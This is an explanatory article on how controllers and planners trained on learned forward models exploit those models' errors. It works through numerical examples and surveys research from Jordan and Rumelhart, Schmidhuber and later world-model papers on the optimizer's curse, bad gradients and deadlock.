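# Controllers exploiting the errors of learned forward models

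## How a controller trained on a learned model comes to use its errors

Model exploitation is a failure in machine learning and automatic control in which a program searches for good actions using a learned model of its environment and settles on behavior that the model wrongly predicts to be good. The behavior then performs worse than predicted when a robot or a game-playing agent carries it out. Researchers have encountered the problem since around 1990, when neural networks began to be used as models for control. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with preference data, still calls it the central vulnerability of this kind of learning.

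The learned part is a *forward model*, a function that predicts the next state of the environment, or the next observation, such as a camera image, from the current state and an action. Engineers fit it to records of what happened after each action. Older texts use the terms "emulator" or "model network". Since 2018 the usual name has been *world model*, especially for functions that predict images or compressed codes of them. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

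The *controller* chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, it is called a policy. A *planner* does the same job by searching for a good action sequence in the forward model each time it has to act. In both cases, the model is used in place of the environment. The program repeatedly feeds the model's prediction back in as its next input to produce a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of states. The *predicted return* is the sum of the rewards along the rollout, and the *actual return is* the total that the same behavior earns in the real environment. The *horizon* is the number of steps that count toward the return. Many methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

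There are two common ways to optimize against such a model. One is to follow its derivatives. Because a neural network is differentiable, the chain rule gives the rate at which the predicted return changes with each action, or with each parameter of the controller, and the optimizer takes small steps in the direction that increases the return. The other is to try many candidates. The cross-entropy method, a standard choice, draws a batch of random action sequences, scores each with a rollout, keeps the best few, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) notes that sampling works well in practice but needs a great many rollouts, while planning by derivatives takes much less computation but had mostly performed worse.

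### An example with one action

Suppose a controller has to choose a single number u between 0 and 3, and the true payoff is 2u − u². The best choice is u = 1, which pays 1. The controller does not have this formula. It has three measurements, at u = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with payoffs of 0, 0.36 and 0.64, and its model is the straight line that fits them best by least squares:

predicted payoff = 0.013 + 1.6u

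The line fits the data well, missing the three points by only 0.013, 0.027 and 0.013. But it slopes upward everywhere, so an optimizer that follows its derivative climbs to the end of the range, u = 3, and a search through many candidates chooses the same point. The line predicts a payoff of 4.81 there, but the real payoff is −3.

An error of at most 0.027 on the data does not guarantee that the optimizer will choose a good action. If the predictions were within ε of the truth for *every* action available to the optimizer, the chosen action could fall short of the best one by at most 2ε, since the model could underrate the best action by ε and overrate the chosen one by ε. Training does not ensure this accuracy, because it minimizes an average over the recorded actions, and the optimizer may choose others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, makes the same point for longer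 tasks, where the model is queried at the states that the new policy visits, and those can differ from the states in the data.

The controller's choice depends on how the model ranks the options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines a model as exploitable if at least two policies rank in one order under the model and in the opposite order in the real environment. The fitted line ranks u = 3 above u = 1, but the true payoff is higher at u = 1. A low average error on past data cannot rule out such a reversal, so the paper argues that predictive accuracy is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning.

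Acting on a fitted model can still be reasonable. Using an estimate as if it were the truth is called *certainty equivalence*, and it has a decent record. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses it as the core baseline for every reinforcement learning problem it treats and finds it typically quite competitive. Problems arise under particular conditions, one of which is present even when the model has no systematic error.

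### Selection

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each is scored with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so anyone who picks that action and expects to get its score will be disappointed by that much on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and described it in decision analysis, where consultants rank projects by estimated value.

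Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume normally distributed errors. Call the action with the highest score A and the truly best action B. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. So A's overestimate, its score minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. The errors do not affect which action is B, so B's overestimate averages zero. A's overestimate therefore averages at least zero.

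The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. With three equal options, the chosen one looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. This rises to about 2.5 for a hundred options and 3.2 for a thousand, a more realistic number of options for a planner that scores candidates in batches. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the truly best one is then chosen more often, but they reduce it less than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that an error in the original simulation gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, when the correct figure is 0.54.

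The effect is also weaker when the options share errors, because an error that shifts every score by the same amount cannot change which option wins. A learned model tends to make similar errors on neighboring actions, so a thousand similar candidates behave like far fewer independent ones. But a shared error can still mislead the search if its size varies across actions. The straight line has, in effect, one error, the missing −u² term. It adds almost nothing to the prediction near the data and a great deal at the far end of the range, so the search for the highest prediction leads to the far end, where the model overestimates most.

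Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian skepticism, which means starting from a prior distribution of plausible true values, pulling each estimate toward it, and ranking by the adjusted estimates. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. These are hard to specify for a neural network with images as inputs.

### Leaving the data

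Better measurements would fix the ten-action case but not the straight line, whose three measurements were already exact. A million more measurements at u = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same line and the same choice. The data cover less than a seventh of the range, and the model's optimum lies outside the part they cover. The model's overestimate grows from 0.61 at u = 1 to 3.21 at u = 2 and 7.81 at u = 3.

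The doubt about what happens at u = 3 is *model uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink if someone collected data there. One way to estimate it is to train an *ensemble* of several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. For example, a parabola through the three points agrees with the line to within 0.027 at every measured action, but at u = 3 the line predicts 4.81 and the parabola −3. The line's errors on the data would not reveal this uncertainty.

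*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) defines model exploitation as optimization finding the parts of the state space where an imperfect model is erroneously optimistic. It reports that planning succeeded when the data covered a particularly broad range of states and actions. Predictions over a longer horizon are more likely to leave the range of the data, because each one starts from the slightly wrong state that the last one produced. Talvitie points out that even minor errors can compound in this way until a model is useless for planning.

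### Wrong derivatives

An optimizer that follows derivatives needs a model with accurate slopes as well as accurate predictions. The true slope of the payoff is 2 − 2u, while the line has a slope of 1.6 everywhere. That is exactly right at u = 0.2, too high at u = 1, where the true slope is 0, and wrong in sign at u = 3, where the true slope is −4. The predicted and actual payoffs both rise from u = 0.2 to u = 1, but beyond that the predicted payoff keeps rising while the actual payoff falls.

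Derivatives can also be wrong where the predictions are nearly perfect. For example, a model might equal the true payoff plus a fine ripple, 0.01·sin(400u). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, so by the 2ε argument a thorough search through candidates loses at most 0.02. But its slope is off by as much as 4. An optimizer that takes small uphill steps from u = 0.2 stops at the top of the nearest ripple, less than 0.02 away, and gets a payoff of about 0.36. Ordinary training does little to prevent such ripples because it penalizes errors in a model's predictions but not in its slopes.

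The ripples are more dangerous when the model works with images. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) studied planners that adjust a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions. They found that a tiny change to almost any state could make the world model predict arrival at the goal in a single step. They compare this to adversarial examples for image classifiers, in which an imperceptible change to the pixels flips the label. Their planner therefore uses the model's derivatives with respect to actions, which behaved more reasonably, and ignores those with respect to states. However, they prove that no differentiable planning objective can ignore the state derivatives entirely and still have only physically consistent plans as its minima, so the planner occasionally uses ordinary gradient descent through the whole rollout.

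To measure how this kind of error affects a planner, Agrawal and colleagues ran its plans in a simulator and subtracted the predicted final distance to the goal from the true one. On a maze task, this gap grew steadily as the planner followed the model's derivatives, so the predicted results kept improving but the plans failed. The cross-entropy method showed practically no gap on the same model. They tried a remedy for each of two possible explanations: that following derivatives leads the planner outside the training data, and that the derivatives themselves behave badly.

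One remedy, aimed at missing data, was to run the planner's own action sequences in the simulator, add the true outcomes to the training set and retrain the model. Success stayed at 76% on a block-pushing task and 80% on a task with a wall to get around. In a maze it rose from 68% to 88%, still below the 92% that the cross-entropy method reached, and the gap between prediction and reality did not close. Another remedy, aimed at bad derivatives, was to train the model on small worst-case disturbances of its inputs, which smooths its response to the actions. Success then rose to 92%, 96% and 98% respectively, and the gap shrank. This suggests that bad derivatives are the more likely cause of failure on these tasks, but the test does not fully separate the two causes because the disturbed inputs also take the model slightly outside its data.

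Controllers do not always exploit model errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared one policy's cumulative returns in its learned model and in the actual environment, and found no sign that the policy was exploiting the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum, which it says is probably because the controller uses a short prediction horizon and replans at every step.

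### Why some errors last

The controller in the example now has a fourth measurement, −3 at u = 3, and refits its line. The slope becomes negative, about −1.15, so the best action according to the line is u = 0. The controller takes that action, receives 0, adds the result to its data and refits the line. The slope stays negative, so the controller keeps choosing u = 0 indefinitely.

| Times the controller has tried u = 0 since the failure | Predicted payoff at u = 0 (true: 0) | Predicted payoff at u = 1 (true: 1) |
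|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.93 |

Monitoring this controller's prediction error would show steady improvement, because the prediction for the action it takes converges on the truth even as the prediction for the best action, which it never takes, gets worse.

The two columns show the two kinds of error. An *optimistic error* makes an action look better than it is. The controller takes that action, and the next fit uses the poor result to correct the prediction, as happened at u = 3 after one bad outcome. A *pessimistic error* makes an action look worse than it is, so the controller avoids the action and never collects the data that could correct the prediction. Schmidhuber uses the word *deadlock* for a controller that repeats one action while its model gets no data on the alternatives. Optimistic errors also persist if the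 model gets no new data from the real environment.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for simple averages. Their main condition is that a higher average so far never makes an option less likely to be sampled next. They also require that when an option is passed over, its results do not affect which of the others is chosen. Under these conditions, the average recorded for each option is, in expectation, at or below its true mean. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins once each, then give a second toss to the one that did better. The expected share of heads recorded for each coin is 0.4375, although the true chance is 0.5. A coin that first lands heads is more likely to get a second toss, which tends to pull its average back toward 0.5, while a coin that first lands tails is more likely to keep its low average.

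The result of Nie and colleagues is compatible with the optimizer's curse, in which estimates come out too high. The curse concerns the winning option at the moment of choice, while their result concerns the averages of all options after the choices have shaped the data. A controller can therefore overestimate the action it is about to take and underestimate the ones it gave up on.

The trap can also arise without the geometry of a straight line, or when u = 0 is not the edge of the range. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies controllers that alternate between estimating one unknown parameter and acting as if the estimate were exact. Keskin and Zeevi credit Lai and Robbins with showing in 1982 that such a controller can get stuck at the boundary of its allowed actions. Their own proof covers cases without a boundary, where the estimates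 converge with positive probability to a wrong value at which the resulting action gives no information about the parameter.

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist that bids for clicks on search advertisements. If the florist bids zero, it still gets visitors but learns nothing about how many more a bid would bring. A planner that acts on its single best estimate, and initially assigns only a 2% probability to clicks responding well to bids, never bids. In every season, it earns less than half the revenue that a fully informed seller would.

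### Three ways out

One escape is to try an action that the model predicts will do badly. Mohammadi's remedy is to draw a possible market at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act as if it were the real one. The florist bids when the draw is a market where bidding is profitable, which first happens after fifty seasons on average with one draw per season, and after about three with one draw per period. Refitting the model to the new data helps only if the model can represent them. In the one-action example, a single trial at u = 1 returns a payoff of 1, the best on record. A controller that chooses the action with the best recorded payoff will keep u = 1, but one that refits the straight line and acts on it will not, because the slope is still negative (about −1.13) and no number of further trials at u = 1 would make it positive.

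A more flexible model can fit the data better and still be wrong a short distance away from them. A parabola through the first three measurements reproduces the true payoff exactly, so the controller picks u = 1 and never visits u = 3. This works so well because the true payoff is a parabola and the measurements are exact. If the middle measurement is 0.34 instead of 0.36, a smaller error than the straight line's largest, the fitted parabola peaks at u = 1.8, where it predicts a payoff of 1.62 and the true payoff is 0.36.

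The remaining option is to keep the flawed model and restrict the search. Suppose the controller may go at most 0.2 beyond its data. Using the original line, it picks u = 0.6, where the predicted payoff is 0.97 and the actual payoff is 0.84. This is slightly less than predicted but better than any of the three payoffs in the data. The restriction limits the damage from each decision but doesn't repair the model. If the controller adds each new result to its data and applies the same rule again, it moves on to 0.8 and 1.0 and then past the best action. This happens because the line slopes upward until the data reach u = 2, where the payoff is back at 0.

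## Jordan and Rumelhart: why an inaccurate model can still train a good controller

Another way to cope with a flawed model is to rely on it for less. The controller that climbed the straight line used its model both to score each action and to find the direction in which to change it. If the real environment supplies the score, the model only has to supply the direction, and it can be quite wrong about everything else. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart, two cognitive scientists, developed this idea around 1990. Their 1992 article, *Forward Models: Supervised Learning with a Distal Teacher*, is the strongest early case for not worrying much about model errors.

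### The distal teacher

Supervised learning, the usual way to train a neural network, needs the correct output for every example, but in control nobody knows the correct outputs. Someone training a robot arm to reach for a cup knows where the hand should end up, but not which joint angles will put it there. Jordan called the joint angles *proximal* variables, because the controller sets them directly, and the hand's position a *distal* variable. A distal teacher specifies only the distal variable. In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) described the general problem as an unknown dynamical system between the actions and the desired outcomes.

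*Feed-forward networks as internal models* (Hoffmann, 2005) explains why the most obvious way to train a controller can fail. The method is to move the arm at random, record where the hand goes, and train a network to map hand positions to joint angles. Several sets of joint angles may put the hand in the same place, and the network learns their average, which may put it somewhere else. If the outcome is u², for example, both u = 2 and u = −2 give 4, but their average, u = 0, gives 0.

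Jordan and Rumelhart's method trains the forward model first, since an action has only one outcome even if an outcome has many possible actions. The controller then receives a target and produces an action, and the training program passes the error in the outcome back through the forward model to work out how the action should change. The forward model's own weights stay fixed during this step. By the chain rule, the change in the controller's weights w is proportional to

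(∂u/∂w)ᵀ · (∂ŷ/∂u)ᵀ · error

where u is the action and ŷ the predicted outcome. The first factor comes from the controller, a network whose derivatives are easy to compute. The second factor should really be ∂y/∂u, the effect of the action on the actual outcome y. But a program can't differentiate a physical arm, so the model's derivatives stand in for the real ones.

### Three errors

It remains to decide which error goes into the formula. Writing y* for the target, there are three candidates:

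- The *prediction error*, y − ŷ, is the actual outcome minus the predicted one.
- The *performance error*, y* − y, is the target minus the actual outcome.
- The *predicted performance error*, y* − ŷ, is the target minus the predicted outcome.

The prediction error trains the forward model. In the lecture slides *Learning with Distal Teachers*, Vijayakumar allows either the performance error or the predicted performance error to train the controller. The predicted performance error is the performance error plus the prediction error, so it equals the performance error when the model is perfect. With an imperfect model, a controller that reduces the predicted performance error to zero still misses the target by the size of the model's error for the chosen action.

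Suppose the real system is y = 2u, the model has learned ŷ = 3u, and the target is 6, so the right action is u = 3. The controller starts at u = 0, and each update adds 0.1 × the model's slope × the error. The last column of the table shows the results for a model with the wrong sign, ŷ = −3u.

| Updates | u, using performance error (model 3u) | u, using predicted performance error (model 3u) | u, using performance error (model −3u) |
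|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 1.98 | −4.68 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.00 | −9.29 |
| Eventually | 3 (outcome 6) | 2 (outcome 4) | runs away |

With the performance error, the updates stop only when 6 − 2u is zero, which is at u = 3 whatever slope the model has. The model overstates the slope by 50%, but this only changes how fast the controller gets there. Each update removes 60% of the remaining error, whereas the true slope would remove 40%. A model slope above 10 would make the controller overshoot by more with each update, but a smaller step size would fix that.

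With the predicted performance error, the updates stop at u = 2, where 6 − 3u is zero but the real outcome is 4. This is about the simplest possible case of model exploitation. More training won't help, because the error that drives it is already zero.

With the wrong-signed model, training on the performance error fails at every positive step size, because each update moves the controller further from the target, and larger errors produce larger updates. Training on the predicted performance error would converge, but to u = −2, where the model predicts the target value of 6 and the actual outcome is −4. Divergence is probably the better failure, since somebody will notice it.

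Vališová (2015), in *Distal teacher learning in robotic arm reaching with active exploration*, tried the method on a simulated arm with five joints. The forward model's predictions of the hand's position were off by about 6% of the arm's length on average. In one variant this model stayed frozen while the controller trained on the performance error, and the actual errors ended up smaller than the predicted ones. This agrees with the 1992 article's claim, for which Schmidhuber also cited Jordan, that the performance error can reach zero even with an imperfect model. In the other variant the model kept learning alongside the controller, and its predictions became nearly perfect. But the controller did only about as well as with the frozen model, and roughly a third of the training runs failed completely. These results come from one small simulation.

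### When the direction is right

With several actions and outcomes, the slopes become matrices of derivatives, or Jacobians. Let J be the real Jacobian, Ĵ the model's, and e the performance error. The squared error falls fastest if the actions change in the direction Jᵀe. The controller changes them in the direction Ĵᵀe instead. A small enough step still reduces the real error if the angle between these two directions is less than 90 degrees, which is to say if

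eᵀ J Ĵᵀ e > 0

For a single action and outcome, this means the two slopes have the same sign. Vemula, Sun and colleagues (2021) assume a version of the condition in *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* and warn that their method may not converge without it.

In more than one dimension, a model's corrections can be right for some targets and wrong for others. Suppose one motor moves a hand to the right and another moves it up, but the model has the two motors swapped. If the target is up and to the right by equal amounts, both motors need the same push, so the swap does no harm. If the target is down and to the right by equal amounts, the model's correction is exactly backward.

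The condition also has to hold everywhere the controller goes. The straight line from the one-action example meets it only up to u = 1, the peak of the true payoff. If the controller aims for a payoff of 2, which no action can produce, it will go past u = 1 even if it measures real payoffs. The payoff then drops, the error grows, and the larger error pushes the controller faster toward u = 3. To stop this, the controller would need an extra rule, such as undoing any step that lowered the real payoff.

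Even a model that gives the right direction for changing the action can make the controller settle on the wrong action if the best achievable error isn't zero. In the example of y = 2u with a target of 6, suppose we add a penalty for effort, so that the controller should minimize (6 − 2u)² + u². The best action is now u = 2.4, with a total penalty of 7.2. A controller that measures real outcomes but uses the model's slope of 3 stops at about u = 2.57, with a penalty of 7.35. One that uses the model for both the outcomes and the slope stops at u = 1.8, with a real penalty of 9. Vemula and colleagues prove bounds with this pattern for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their worst-case bounds for the two methods differ only by a constant factor when the model is nearly right, but the method that measures real outcomes has a growing advantage as the model gets worse. They saw the same pattern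 in simulations of a pendulum whose mass was wrong in the model and a quadrotor flying in wind that the model left out.

Long action sequences are harder because the derivative of the final state with respect to the first action is a product of the derivatives at every step. If a model's derivatives are each 10% too large, their product is about 117 times too large after 50 steps. *Trust What Repeats* measured how useful such derivatives are.

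*Trust What Repeats* (2026) studies humanoid robots that track recorded motions. It changed the robots' actions along a world model's gradient and measured how much of the predicted gain appeared in a simulator. Where the gradient was below its median size, 94% of the gain appeared, and the sign of the change was right for 97% of starting states. Where the gradient was more than thirty times the median, only 1% of the gain appeared, but the sign was still right for 65% of states, compared with 50% for guessing. The gradient's direction was therefore more reliable than its size, as Jordan and Rumelhart's argument requires, but not reliable enough to justify relying on the largest gradients.

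### Accurate predictions, useless derivatives

The opposite case, an accurate model with bad derivatives like the one with the fine ripple, arose in an early extension of the method. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1989) applied the method to balancing a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback is a signal that the pole has tipped too far or the cart has reached the end of its track, which may come long after the mistake that caused it. The forward model therefore predicts one divided by the number of steps until failure, given the current state and the force on the cart. If its output at the next step is 0.1, meaning ten steps to go, the training target for the current step is 1/11. At the moment of failure, the target is 1.

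The ideal output is zero, meaning the pole never falls, so the controller's error signal is zero minus the model's output. This is a predicted performance error, and a model that wrongly predicted safety would leave the controller with nothing to correct. To protect against this, the model keeps learning from real failures, at a higher learning rate than the controller (0.3 against 0.05). The controller learned to balance the pole in eighteen of twenty runs and got stuck in local minima in the other two. When Jordan and Jacobs searched a grid of 10,000 settings of the controller's weights, only 15 could balance the pole.

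But learning was slow, typically taking 5,000 to 30,000 failures. In *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* (1991), Brody traced this to redundant inputs. The model receives both the state and the force, but the controller computes the force from the state, so the two never vary independently in the data. Suppose the controller's current rule is u = s, and the correct prediction is s + u. Then 2s, 2u and 5s − 3u all give the correct prediction on every example, but their derivatives with respect to u are 0, 2 and −3, while the true derivative is 1. A model with no prediction error on these examples can therefore change the controller in the wrong direction, unlike the model that was off by 50%, which changed it in the right direction.

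Jordan and Jacobs knew of this risk. They reported that training tends to find meaningful weights for the action anyway, and they encouraged this with a higher learning rate on the action's connections. Brody describes how the problem can persist even though the model receives different forces for the same state as the controller changes. The model predicts the outcome of the current action correctly but has the wrong slope there. The controller follows that slope to a new action, and the model shifts just enough to predict the new outcome correctly. The slope stays wrong, so the controller moves again. Some networks got stuck this way, far from the best action, once the slope had flattened to zero. Adding noise to the force breaks the redundancy, but then the model also has to predict the effects of future noise, which takes a long time to learn.

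Brody's remedy was to add a second network, a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and the force. He trained it beforehand on examples from the whole range of states and forces, so that the two varied independently, and then froze it. The failure predictor now received only the predicted next state, with no separate force input to interfere. Three of the eleven networks never learned, but most of the others learned within 100 to 300 failures, 50 to 100 times faster than before. Training the world model took 200 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 400 seconds for the whole system. This training requires either starting the cart in any chosen state or applying random forces until it has been in nearly every state, which gets harder with each variable added to the state.

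### Where the truck's error came from

In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow trained a network to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. A forward model, which they call an emulator, first learned from random steering how the truck moves. The controller then steered the truck for a whole run. When the truck stopped, the program compared the trailer's final position and angle with the desired ones and passed the error back through a series of copies of the emulator, one for each step of the run.

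The truck's final error was measured with the actual truck kinematics (the equations of the simulated truck) and passed back through the emulator. This is explicit in the paper, though the abstract's description of the controller as learning "to control the emulator" could suggest that the final error came from the emulator too. The truck backer-upper therefore trained on the performance error, and errors in its emulator could distort the corrections but not the final score. Near the end of training, the typical error was about 3% of a truck length in alignment with the dock and 7 degrees in the trailer's angle.

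This took about 20,000 backups, which is easy in a simulation but infeasible with a real truck. Once the model exists, computing the predicted performance error takes no further trials, which is the main reason to use it despite its faults.

### Real trajectories, borrowed derivatives

A good simulator can measure the results of a controller's actions even if it isn't differentiable. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, used learned models with observations from the environment instead of predicted trajectories, which limits how far model errors can compound. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, tested how much this matters. In their method, a simulator runs the trajectory and a learned model supplies the derivatives at the states the simulator reached.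 On average, this nearly doubled final performance compared with a version in which the learned model also produced the trajectory. In a differentiable simulator, where they could compute the true gradients, their method's gradients also pointed closer to the true ones than that version's did.

The model that supplies the derivatives can even be deliberately inaccurate. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) uses an accurate model of a flying robot to compute states and a simplified one to compute derivatives. The simplified model leaves out the delay before the robot reaches the commanded thrust and rotation. The accurate model's derivatives take a lot of computation and can destabilize training. Using the simplified ones improved training without hurting performance.

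On a physical machine, each trial takes time and may break something, so the method is practical only if it needs few trials. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) evaluates the controller on real trajectories and uses an inaccurate model only to work out how to change the controller. The paper reports near-optimal performance in the real system with a crude model and a few real trials.

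The scalar example suggests why a few trials can be enough. After a trial at u with outcome y, the model predicts that a change of Δu will produce y + 3Δu, and the controller picks the Δu that makes this prediction equal 6. Starting from u = 0, the next three trials are at u = 2, 2.67 and 2.89, with outcomes of 4, 5.33 and 5.78. Training on the predicted performance error settled on the wrong action u = 2, but here the controller measures an outcome of 4 at u = 2 and keeps adjusting.

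## Schmidhuber and Thrun, 1990–1991: gradients through imperfect network models

Jordan and Rumelhart's controller needs a target outcome, such as a position for the hand. In many tasks, the only feedback is that something bad has happened, such as a pole falling over or a robot hitting a wall. In 1990 Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, described a system for such tasks and listed what could go wrong when a model and a controller learn at the same time. His list includes many of the problems that came up later, but it omits an important one.

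### Pain, pleasure and two networks

Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes a system with a controller and a model. Both are recurrent networks, so their internal activity carries a memory of earlier inputs. They need this memory because the current input may not be enough to choose a good action. For example, a single camera frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is rolling.

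Besides its ordinary inputs, the controller has a few input units that signal pain or pleasure. Each has a fixed desired value, which is zero for pain. The model takes the controller's inputs and actions and predicts all of the controller's next inputs. It has to predict the ordinary inputs too, because actions often lead to pain through them. For example, a push changes the angle of the pole, which later causes pain.

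At every time step, the program does the following:

1. The controller computes an action from its inputs and its memory.
2. The program carries out the action in the environment and reads the new inputs.
3. The model predicts those inputs without seeing them.
4. The program adjusts the model to reduce its squared prediction error, and the controller to bring pain and pleasure closer to their desired values.

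In the last step, each weight w of the controller changes by

α · Σ (c − r) · ∂r̂/∂w

where α is the learning rate, r is the activation of a pain or pleasure unit, c is its desired value, r̂ is the model's prediction of r, and the sum runs over all such units. The derivative accumulates over time. A weight affects an action, the action affects the next inputs (according to the model), those inputs affect the next action, and so on.

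In this formula, r is the pain that actually arrived, so the formula combines the performance error of the previous section with derivatives from a model. A model that wrongly predicts safety cannot bring c − r to zero. Both networks also receive the real inputs at each step instead of earlier predictions, so errors in the predicted states don't compound.

The model can still weaken the correction. Its output units are sigmoid functions, so the derivative contains the factor r̂(1 − r̂), which shrinks toward zero as r̂ approaches 0 or 1. The factor is 0.25 when the model predicts a pain of 0.5, but about 0.01 when it predicts 0.01. Other things equal, a confident false prediction of safety therefore makes the correction about 25 times smaller than a prediction of 0.5 would.

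Schmidhuber also describes an extension in which the model's pain units learn to predict the discounted sum of all future pain. Each prediction is trained toward the next pain plus γ times the next prediction. The controller minimizes the predictions themselves, without the protection of measured pain, so a false prediction of safety can mislead it, as with Jordan and Jacobs's pole balancer. Planning inside the model carries the same risk. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, recalls that the early systems could also train the controller in simulated trials, with the model's outputs replacing the environment and the model's weights held fixed.

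The algorithm has two versions. In the *sequential* version, the model first learns from random behavior, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. In the *parallel* version, both learn at once, so the model can concentrate on the situations the controller actually encounters and adapt to a changing environment. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990), Schmidhuber calls the sequential version safer, but it is bound to fail once the environment has changed significantly.

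### What can go wrong when both networks learn

Schmidhuber first worries that an imperfect model gives the controller wrong gradients. He answers that if the model's error reached zero, the controller would in time follow the gradients of a perfect model of everything it can observe. He concedes that training can get stuck in a local minimum before that happens, but cites Jordan's point that the model need not be perfect. The companion paper adds that wrong gradients should not be a serious problem as long as the model keeps improving.

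The argument from zero error is weaker than it looks because, as Brody found, correct predictions don't guarantee correct slopes.

The second problem is forgetting. When the controller moves into a new region, training the model there may overwrite the weights that described the old one. Suppose a model of the payoff 2u − u² keeps only the straight line that fits near the latest action. At u = 0 the line is 2u, so the best action within the range appears to be u = 3. The predicted payoff there is 6, but the real one is −3. At u = 3 the line becomes 9 − 4u, which predicts a payoff of 9 at u = 0. A controller that jumps to the predicted best action will alternate between 0 and 3 forever, even after trying both many times.

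Small steps would avoid this. A controller that moves a little way along the current slope and then lets the model adapt will settle at u = 1, because it only needs the line to be accurate nearby. Schmidhuber does assume small learning rates, but for the more general reason that changing weights at every time step can make learning unstable. His 2015 design deals with forgetting more directly by storing every observation, retraining the model on that record in a "sleep phase", and freezing the model while the controller learns. He remarks that people normally don't keep such a record, but that the storage had become affordable.

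Deadlock, the last item on the list, can occur even if the model predicts the outcome of every executed action perfectly. The controller reaches a point where, according to the model, no small change would reduce the pain, so it repeats the same action. The model already predicts that action's outcome correctly, so the new data don't change the model either, and both networks stop learning. The companion paper describes a controller that goes on performing "the same silly actions all the time". The controller that kept choosing u = 0 after its one bad experience was deadlocked in this way.

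This list covers misleading gradients and missing data, but not the tendency of an optimizer to find actions that a model overrates. Schmidhuber presents a wrong gradient as a fault that may push the controller in any direction, and he attributes deadlock to a model that underrates the alternatives or shows no way toward them. One likely reason for the omission is that his main algorithm does little to encourage this tendency, since real pain enters every update and the parallel version soon corrects an overrated action. He comes closer to the idea in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), where he warns of "unexpected results" if a controller learns on the assumption that its world model is correct, but he does not say that those results would be biased toward behavior that the model overrates.

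### Randomness and curiosity

One remedy for deadlock is to make the controller's actions random and let it learn how random they should be. Schmidhuber calls this *adaptive randomness* and takes the technique from Ronald Williams. Each output of the controller becomes a pair of units, one for the mean μ and one for the spread σ. The action is

y = μ + zσ

where z comes from a standard normal distribution. The derivative with respect to a weight is then

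∂y/∂w = ∂μ/∂w + z · ∂σ/∂w, with z = (y − μ)/σ

When the sampled z is positive, the action is above the mean. The update then raises both the mean and the spread if the model's gradient points toward a larger action, and lowers both if it points toward a smaller one. The spread therefore grows when random deviations go in a useful direction and shrinks when they don't.

The weakness of this remedy is that the gradient comes from the model whose gaps the randomness is supposed to fill. Suppose that the predicted penalty is y²/2 and the mean has settled at the minimum, μ = 0. The update to the spread is −αz²σ, which averages −ασ. With α = 0.1, the spread shrinks by 10% per update on average, and about 12% of it is left after twenty updates. A deadlocked controller is at this kind of minimum, so its random actions have to reveal something that changes the model before they die out.

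Schmidhuber's more ambitious remedy, in the 1990 papers, is to give the controller extra reinforcement whenever the model's prediction differs from the real outcome. The model gets an additional output that predicts its own error, and the controller follows gradients toward actions for which that output is high. As the model learns, its error falls and the extra reward disappears, so the controller moves on to other actions. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, explains that the system needed this reward because the model starts out untrained and the controller has to invent experiments that the model can learn from.

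One controller in these papers seeks out model errors because Schmidhuber rewards it for finding them. It carries out each action in the real environment, and the result becomes training data for the model. The same search inside a frozen model would find errors without correcting them.

Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments Encoded as Neural Networks*, argue that a reward for surprises distracts the controller from its task only temporarily, because the surprise reward for an outcome disappears once the model has learned to predict it, while the task reward continues. This holds only for outcomes the model can learn to predict. If an action tosses a fair coin, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A controller rewarded for this error could keep tossing the coin forever,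 and the data would not improve the model.

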